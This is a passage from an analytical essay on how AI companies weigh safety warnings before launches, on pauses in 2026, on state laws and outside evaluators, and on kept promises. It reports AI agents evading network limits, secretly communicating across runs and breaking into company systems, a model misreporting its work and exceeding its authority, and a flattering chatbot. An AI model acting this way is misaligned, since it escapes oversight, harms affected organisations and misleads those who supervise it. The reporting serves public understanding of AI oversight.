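The numbers were a poor guide to this problem. People often like being flattered, so a more flattering model would score better on user approval, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that could have counted against it. Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers couldn't quantify their concern.

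OpenAI could have taken a few more days to find out what felt wrong. That would have been much less disruptive than cancelling the release, and a company that cancelled whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little. OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline in its account, so this case is better evidence of how a company weighs warnings than of how a launch date affects that judgment.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even if the metrics looked good. It also planned to test for flattery and to let some users try updates early and give feedback. OpenAI did hold back a model for deception 17 months later, but it based that decision on test results. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would now stop a launch because experts felt something was wrong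 with the model.

### The test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

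Microsoft said the joint review body did approve the public version of Bing, released in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The missing approval therefore may not have changed much, since the reviewers approved a version that also behaved badly.

The episode added to the directors' distrust of Altman. They fired him in November 2023, and he returned five days later with a largely new board. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay launches. The committee can use that power only on launches it knows about, and in India nobody had asked for approval. Microsoft had the model on its own servers and could offer it to users without anyone at OpenAI approving it. The two companies could have prevented this with a technical lock that opened only after both had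 approved a release.

### The Hugging Face incident

Several of the decisions to wait in 2026 followed a serious failure at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around limits on their network access and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, all without a person directing the individual steps.

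*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and erased their message board, the agents built another one within days of the tests restarting. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, where early signs of danger looked minor or ambiguous to the people who first saw them.

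After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

### Five decisions to wait

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Cost to the company | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release, April 2026 | Its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | No end date for this version | Lost sales (amount unknown) and up to $100 million in free use | Not named |
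| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | The Hugging Face incident and signs that Astra might be at the Critical level | Two weeks, but longer for its largest run | Delays to research | Not named; Altman explained it |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | An agent reached the internet | 11 days | A competitive cost (amount unknown) | Not named |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on honesty and staying within its authority | Permanent | A launch planned for October | Not named; Saachi Jain explained it |
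| Anthropic postpones pretraining and holds new general releases, November 2026 | Higher safety and security standards | At least six weeks for pretraining | "Costly delays" and more than 100 reassigned staff | Not named; Amodei explained it |

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including large technology companies, so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to limit the release. The company later began selling models of this class to the public as Fable, with stronger safeguards, and kept Mythos for approved organisations.

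OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's August pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Besides pausing reinforcement learning, OpenAI stopped using its most capable models for research tasks that could run code or reach the internet. Help Net Security reported that many of these tasks were still waiting for more secure systems when the two-week pause ended. Altman said the company was keeping its commitment to step in when models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

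Despite the August pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after designating it the first model at the Critical level. The company hasn't said how long the pause delayed the launch, if it did.

The second pause began less than three weeks after the Astra launch. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead links the pause to agents' activity on government websites. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes that activity as access to publicly available information. OpenAI had disclosed several incidents at about the same time, so both explanations may be partly right.

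During that pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not one of the paused models. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

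Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, but OpenAI may have achieved this by making it more likely to exceed its authority. The company hoped to train the same base model further for later releases.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. It also paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to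 safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would also use up between an eighth and a quarter of the six- to 12-month lead that Amodei thinks American models have over Chinese ones.

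### Warnings that stopped a release and warnings that didn't

The two launches and five holds don't show how often companies listen to warnings. Outsiders know about the GPT-4o update because it failed in public, and about the India test because former insiders talked. The companies explained all five holds themselves. Companies may have ignored many other warnings without causing visible harm, and many small delays may never have become news.

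The cases suggest that a warning is easier to act on when test results support it and customers would dislike the fault. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's safety staff could point to tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression, and the numbers contradicted it. Customers would also have disliked GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, since a business doesn't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. Altman said on television that shelving it was part of the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. The flattering GPT-4o pleased users, at least at first, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it.

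OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's postponement mainly affected training. Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra are the only finished models that a company is known to have kept from general release. A training pause can prevent harm inside the company, and it comes before anyone has invited customers to a launch. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more awkward for OpenAI than a training pause, because the decision became public the day before the company's annual developer conference, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted.

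### Why the companies waited

The companies' published rules explain little about these decisions. In February 2026, before both of its holds, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. OpenAI's framework did require it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. That rule may have contributed to the August pause, but OpenAI acted before it had decided that Astra was at that level, and the pause covered other models as well. The framework's thresholds don't explain the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra either, because they cover dangerous abilities, not whether a model lies about its work.

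OpenAI's rules also lagged behind its models. In April 2025, the company expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026, with Astra approaching that level, it was still rewriting the framework, which mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Visible incidents best explain OpenAI's two training pauses, since each pause closely followed one and the company used the time to close the kinds of gaps the incidents had exposed. They can't explain the Mythos hold, which came three months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's November delay. The summer's events may still have influenced that delay. In August, Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require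 a pause like OpenAI's, but by November it had decided it needed stronger safeguards.

A company can also delay a release because it loses little by waiting. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI cancelled its successor, so customers still had a new model to use. Anthropic had updated Fable and Mythos three weeks before it announced its November delay. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. Pausing training could have freed some chips for those customers, although OpenAI didn't give this as a reason, and a shortage caused by Astra's launch can't explain a pause in August.

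OpenAI's commercial position in late September wasn't especially safe, however. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had a clear lead and that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra strengthened that lead. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that its training pause had hurt its competitive position and that it had acted without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. If companies waited only when they were safely ahead, one would expect OpenAI to have released the model.

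The most cynical explanation is that the companies wanted publicity, and the timing gives this some support. OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and around the time Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. Anthropic's announcement came 11 days after its stock market debut, which had drawn more than 100 protesters to its headquarters.

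*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares then rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. That is about $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. The rise suggests that a company can announce a delay without frightening its shareholders, though one day's opening price is weak evidence and investors may have been reacting to something else.

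A desire for good publicity would explain announcing a pause better than it would explain the pause itself. OpenAI told the public about its two-week pause in August, after the pause had ended. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also meant admitting that its newest model was more deceptive than the last one, which a company seeking good publicity would be unlikely to volunteer. Moving more than 100 people away from building models is a large sacrifice if the only aim is a favourable headline.

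Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act in line with its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that means a real short-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that aren't obvious.

Both explanations can apply at once. After an incident, a company expects to suffer more from the next one, through lawsuits and lost trust, and after a recent launch, it loses less by waiting. Both make a delay more attractive, even to executives who care only about profit. A harder test would be a company that is behind its rivals, has had no recent incident, and still delays a finished model that its customers want. None of the five cases meets all these conditions.

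### Delays from an unknown date

Outsiders can measure a delay only if they know the original date. The original dates for GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model became widely known through news of the delays, and they come from the companies or from insiders who spoke to reporters. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would not begin pretraining in November. If its chips or data wouldn't have been ready until mid-December anyway, safety work caused perhaps three weeks of the six-week delay.

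This doesn't mean Anthropic misled anyone. Large projects often have several target dates, and the people working on them may disagree about which was realistic. But a company gets more credit for a safety delay than for an ordinary one, so it has a reason to cite safety when a project is late.

The effect on the launch is even harder to check. If Anthropic starts pretraining six weeks late and every later stage takes as long as planned, the launch also moves back six weeks. If the launch date stays the same, the company has to make up the six weeks elsewhere, and shortening the final tests is an obvious option. A delay made for safety could then reduce the time left for safety testing.

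### Named owners and two clocks

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, proposes a remedy that a company could adopt without waiting for its rivals or a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that every important decision about an AI system should have a named owner, "not a committee, function, or title". Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision. It would add the outcome later.

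The public would see a summary with the owner's name. The names of people who objected would stay confidential, so that a junior employee could say no without being punished. The record would also cover choices made long before a launch, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. This might have helped with the traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May, because someone would have had to sign the judgment that it was unimportant.

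Companies would also publish two "clocks", the time spent building a system and the time spent checking it. If building time fell from ten weeks to six while checking time fell from four weeks to one, readers could see that the company had cut a much larger share of its checking time, but not how thorough the checks were. Companies also test models during training, so a company that tested for four weeks during training and two weeks afterward might report either six weeks of checking or two. Comparing companies would require a common definition of each clock.

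Rosenbacke and colleagues want evidence that people can use their power to stop a system. They say a company should show that it has used this power or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that it has done neither. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone objected. A company could inflate that number, however, by making careless proposals and then correcting them. They don't want to rank companies by how often they stop a system.

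Naming one person might make executives too cautious, or encourage colleagues to leave all the blame with that person. Rosenbacke and colleagues respond that reviewers should judge how someone made a decision, not how it turned out. A reasonable decision with a bad result would be defensible, but ignoring a warning without giving a written reason would not. However, the company would still have to include the warning in the record, and it could leave out its original planned launch date. If the company added that date and gave the record to an independent body before the tests began, someone could check later claims about delays.

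They compare their idea to the final check before a rocket launch, when each team in turn says "go" or "no-go" and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. Challenger's launch had such checks. NASA also asked for Thiokol's recommendation in writing, and a vice-president signed it after the company's senior representative at the launch site refused. The signature showed who had endorsed the launch, but the officials who gave the final approval still didn't know that engineers had objected. A record of objections would therefore help only if the person deciding had to read it before the launch.

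## What legal duties and outside evaluators change

Until recently, an American AI company that broke a safety promise risked little more than bad publicity. California can now fine it, and New York and Illinois will be able to from January 2027. Outside evaluators have also begun working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But neither the state laws nor the evaluators can block a launch on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

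### Publishing a framework, following it and meeting a standard

A law can require a company to publish a safety framework, to follow it, or to meet a safety standard set by the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

The main duties in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, and the risks of models that only employees use. The company decides what to promise on each subject, so doing one week of testing would break the law if it had promised three weeks, but probably not if it had promised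 "appropriate" testing.

The law also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law does not cover promises about copyright tools or flattering chatbots.

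New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of these duties. The New York State Senate's amended text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects. It also creates a state office that can write further reporting rules.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and was the first state law to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. However, an auditor who checks only whether a company kept its promises cannot report that those promises were too weak.

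The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a company can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that it meets them. Zhu notes that signatories must keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. The code is closer to a fixed standard than the American laws because it sets minimums, such as 20 business days for most outside evaluations. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the AI Act.

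### When each duty falls due

| Duty | When it falls due | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the model and its catastrophic risks | Before or at release | California, New York |
| Give the AI Office a report on the model's risks | Normally by release | EU code |
| Publish a changed framework and justify the change | Within 30 days of a material change | California, New York |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, unless the company arranges another schedule | California, New York |
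| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | California, New York |
| Undergo an independent compliance audit | Every year from 2028 | Illinois |

California and New York count a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use. Calling the model "experimental", as Google did in 2025 to defend a missing model card, makes no difference under this definition. The definition excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, and a company might try to claim that a public trial qualifies. Each company's framework also describes how the company decides when an updated model has changed enough to need a new report.

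The 30-day rule leaves a larger gap, because a company could weaken its framework, release a model the next day that would have violated the old version, and explain the change four weeks later. Zhu adds that a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing every commitment it changed, and argues that the law should require such a list.

### Fines and the cost of delay

California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act. Illinois has the same limits as New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

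A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.37 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals about 17.5 hours of revenue. Comparing the fine with revenue overstates the cost of delay, because a company that postpones a new model by a day keeps selling its old ones and loses only the extra profit the new model would have earned. It may also recover some of that profit later from customers who wait.

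Suppose that a new model would raise revenue by 10% and that half of the extra revenue would be profit. The table compares a company at the threshold with one 100 times larger. (These figures are only illustrative.)

| | $500 million a year | $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue per day | $1.37 million | $137 million |
| Time taken to earn $1 million in revenue | 17.5 hours | 10.5 minutes |
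| Profit lost per day of delay | $68,500 | $6.85 million |
| Delay that costs as much as a $1 million fine | 14.6 days | 3.5 hours |

The smaller company might wait a week to avoid the fine, but the larger one would save more money by paying it than by delaying even one day. A company that thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of paying the fine would value it at $250,000 and have even less reason to wait. But a company that skips a report, ignores its framework and misstates its compliance could be fined three times.

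A company also risks more than the fine. A bank or hospital may hesitate to buy from a developer that has broken its own safety rules. RAISE doesn't let private citizens sue over a breach of the act, but RAISE and SB 53 both leave other legal duties in place. Someone harmed by a model could still sue under ordinary liability law, and might use the company's published framework as evidence of what it knew it should do.

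An order to stop selling a model could cost a developer far more than these fines, but SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. New York bars large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety. The specific penalty for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

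The EU has stronger powers under its AI Act, which lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the $50 billion company, 3% is $1.5 billion, as much as it would lose from 219 days of delay. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are the most the Commission can do, and a regulator may be reluctant to use such powers against a popular product.

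### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that the company had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. It said the requirement was meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence this one could. California's attorney general would not say whether he was investigating, and announced no penalty at the time.

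A judge would have had to decide what OpenAI meant by the sentence to settle the dispute. SB 53 also exempts statements about compliance that a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so an ambiguous framework makes it harder to prove that a company misled anyone.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. The suit is at an early stage, and its claims are still allegations. They also cover more than launches, since the break-in happened during internal testing.

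SB 53's incident-reporting rules might not have covered the break-in. They apply when an incident causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. For a break-in that injured nobody, the duty to report would probably depend on whether the agents' behaviour met the deception test.

SB 53 may also help regulators learn about problems before an accident. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation or a substantial danger to the authorities. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. A tester can therefore report that the company skipped a promised evaluation, though the protection does not cover every employee.

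### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also calls for outside evaluation.

The accord is not legally binding, and it covers only the six companies that signed. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement sets no common testing method or auditor. Each company can choose its evaluator and negotiate what that evaluator will see.

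In those negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to sources cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

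Ten days later, Anthropic announced relatively generous terms for METR. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest tier need approval to publish.

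OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

- Apollo Research is placing six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a research lab, is looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
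- Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, is analysing training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are more restrictive than METR's with Anthropic. OpenAI can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds, and it chooses which employees Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

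In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the accord, which commits it to less than the pledge does. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it may still give evaluators more access.

An earlier pilot suggests that this kind of access can improve safety. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only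 a broad summary in October, more than two months after the review ended. However, publishing the weaknesses before OpenAI had fixed them could have helped attackers.

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

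None of these arrangements gives an evaluator the power to stop a launch. If METR found a serious danger the day before Anthropic planned to release a model, it could warn the company and later publish its finding, but Anthropic would still decide whether to release the model. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are also about twice the interval between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI could release another model before Apollo finishes.

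### Amodei's legislative proposal

In November 2026, Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require frontier AI companies to adopt many of these arrangements. Developers would have to assess risks before training advanced models, using them internally, or releasing them. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.

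The largest change would be to let the government block a model it judged unsafe, a proposal described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The government could also prevent companies from training or using models that had passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards. If Congress adopted these rules, American law would have a fixed safety standard that someone outside the company could enforce before release.

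Amodei also proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, so that people have time to study it first. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to try this with a 14-day wait. Anthropic's wait exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposed, which is consistent with his view that one company can't slow down as much as a whole industry could.

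The November essay is only an outline, but Anthropic published a more detailed framework in June. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework would apply to companies that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York. Amodei compared the system he wanted to the inspection of new aircraft.

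Some critics consider Amodei's proposal too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Amodei thinks a ban or general pause is infeasible and undesirable.

### Objections to binding rules

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers let the largest companies shape the law and then shut out competitors who can't afford as many lawyers. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would gain the power to block a model.

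The revenue thresholds partly address the complaint about competitors. A start-up with $20 million in sales would be exempt from the main duties, though a successful challenger would eventually cross the thresholds. Anthropic's support for binding rules doesn't reveal much about its motives, because a company would ask for them whether it wanted to burden its rivals or to slow down without losing its place. The details of the proposal are more informative. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and Mowshowitz quotes his view that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The concern about officials is harder to dismiss, and any law that lets them block a model would need an appeals process and clear limits.

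President Trump has argued that strict regulation could slow American progress and let China catch up. If a wait of 60 to 90 days stopped all progress, it would use up a sixth to a half of the six- to 12-month lead Amodei thinks American models have. The real loss should be smaller, because the rule restricts only the use of a new model to build its successors, and companies could continue that research with older models. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to slow China down. Whether American companies would keep their lead depends on how well the controls work and how much of a company's progress comes from its newest model.

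A company can also comply with the current state laws without making a model safer. It can publish a summary of a weak test on launch day and meet its deadline. Anthropic supported the state laws but argued in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. Still, a company that has to record its test results before release can't easily claim later that it didn't know about a danger, and SB 53 requires it to keep the unredacted version of any redacted material for five years.

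A law that punishes broken promises gives companies another reason to write vague ones. A company could replace a commitment to a fixed number of testing days with a promise to consult outsiders when appropriate. It would have to publish and justify the change, but it would then be less likely to be fined.

Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, since staff were discussing such a revision before California passed it. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document whose language closely follows SB 53. Zhu found a changelog describing four versions of that framework between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from its website. Outsiders could read the company's description of the changes but couldn't check it against the old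 texts.

Keeping a separate legal document may let a company make bolder promises elsewhere, since not every promise becomes a legal duty. It may also lead readers to assume that the law covers promises it doesn't. Lawmakers could limit the incentive to promise less by setting minimum requirements, such as a testing period or a level of security, that apply whatever a company's own documents say. They would have to keep those requirements up to date, which is difficult when companies release new models every few months.

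## Which commitments survive

Wang and colleagues' study of the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 is the closest thing to a survey of kept and broken AI promises. It compares 16 companies and eight kinds of promise, but it covers their record only up to the end of 2024, so it can't show which promises companies broke as a launch approached. Experiments on programmers and a study of corporate climate targets provide some of the missing evidence.

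### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company tested its own models, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered every risk on the list. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

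The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Scores varied even more by type of promise than by company.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 64% |
| Researching societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
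| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Building AI for society's problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

Eight of the companies received full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images even though they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84%. For model weights, the study gives both 17% and 23%. The figures differ because one table gives the data company Palantir full credit, while the text lists it among eleven companies that scored zero.

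Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. But all six forum members signed in July, and the only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that signing early mattered less than whatever the forum's members have in common, such as their size. Most members also gained a point directly from their membership, because one indicator was whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks. That explains about three percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and other companies.

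A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no published proof that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that explained exactly how it guards its model weights would help thieves, so the 17% score for weight security probably understates how much security work companies do. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators on weights, so companies can disclose some of their security work without giving much away.

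Some scores may be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also can't show whether companies did these things because they had promised to or would have done them anyway. OpenAI's high score doesn't cover its pledge of computing power to the Superalignment team, which was not one of the White House commitments.

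### Programmers and passwords

Password storage is a good test of whether people do safety work that nobody will notice. If a website stores its users' passwords as plain text, a thief who gets into the database can read them all. A careful programmer instead stores a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the password. The site works just as well either way, so customers can't see the difference by using it.

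Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) asked 40 computer science students to build a registration page and told only half of them to store passwords securely. Of the 20 who were not told, two tried to store them securely and both failed. Of the 20 who were told, 12 achieved some security. More than half of the students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer.

In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its programmer and hired 43 freelancers for €100 or €200 each. They left one out of the comparison because he suspected he was in a study. Of the 21 freelancers they had asked for secure password storage, 13 provided it in their first version, compared with four of the 21 they hadn't asked.

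The researchers counted any hash as secure, even methods that were long out of date. On their seven-point scale, a score of 6 matches good industry practice. Five of the 21 freelancers who were asked for "secure" storage reached it, compared with two of the 21 who weren't. Another five of those asked scored only 1. The request led many more freelancers to add some protection, but often only the minimum.

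Every freelancer delivered a working page, because the researchers refused to accept one that didn't work. The researchers also sent back pages that stored passwords in plain text, after which the number of freelancers who stored passwords securely rose from 17 to 29 out of 43. The typical repair took about three hours, on a job that had taken three days.

Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 80 freelancers, who could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Of the 20 who got no special instructions, 15 left the passwords unprotected. Of the 20 told to use an AI tool but given no security instruction, 17 left them unprotected. Only three of the 20 told to store passwords securely left them unprotected. When the researchers sent the unprotected versions back, the average score of the group without instructions rose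 from 1.3 to 5.2, higher than the 4.0 that the group with the security instruction averaged on its first attempt.

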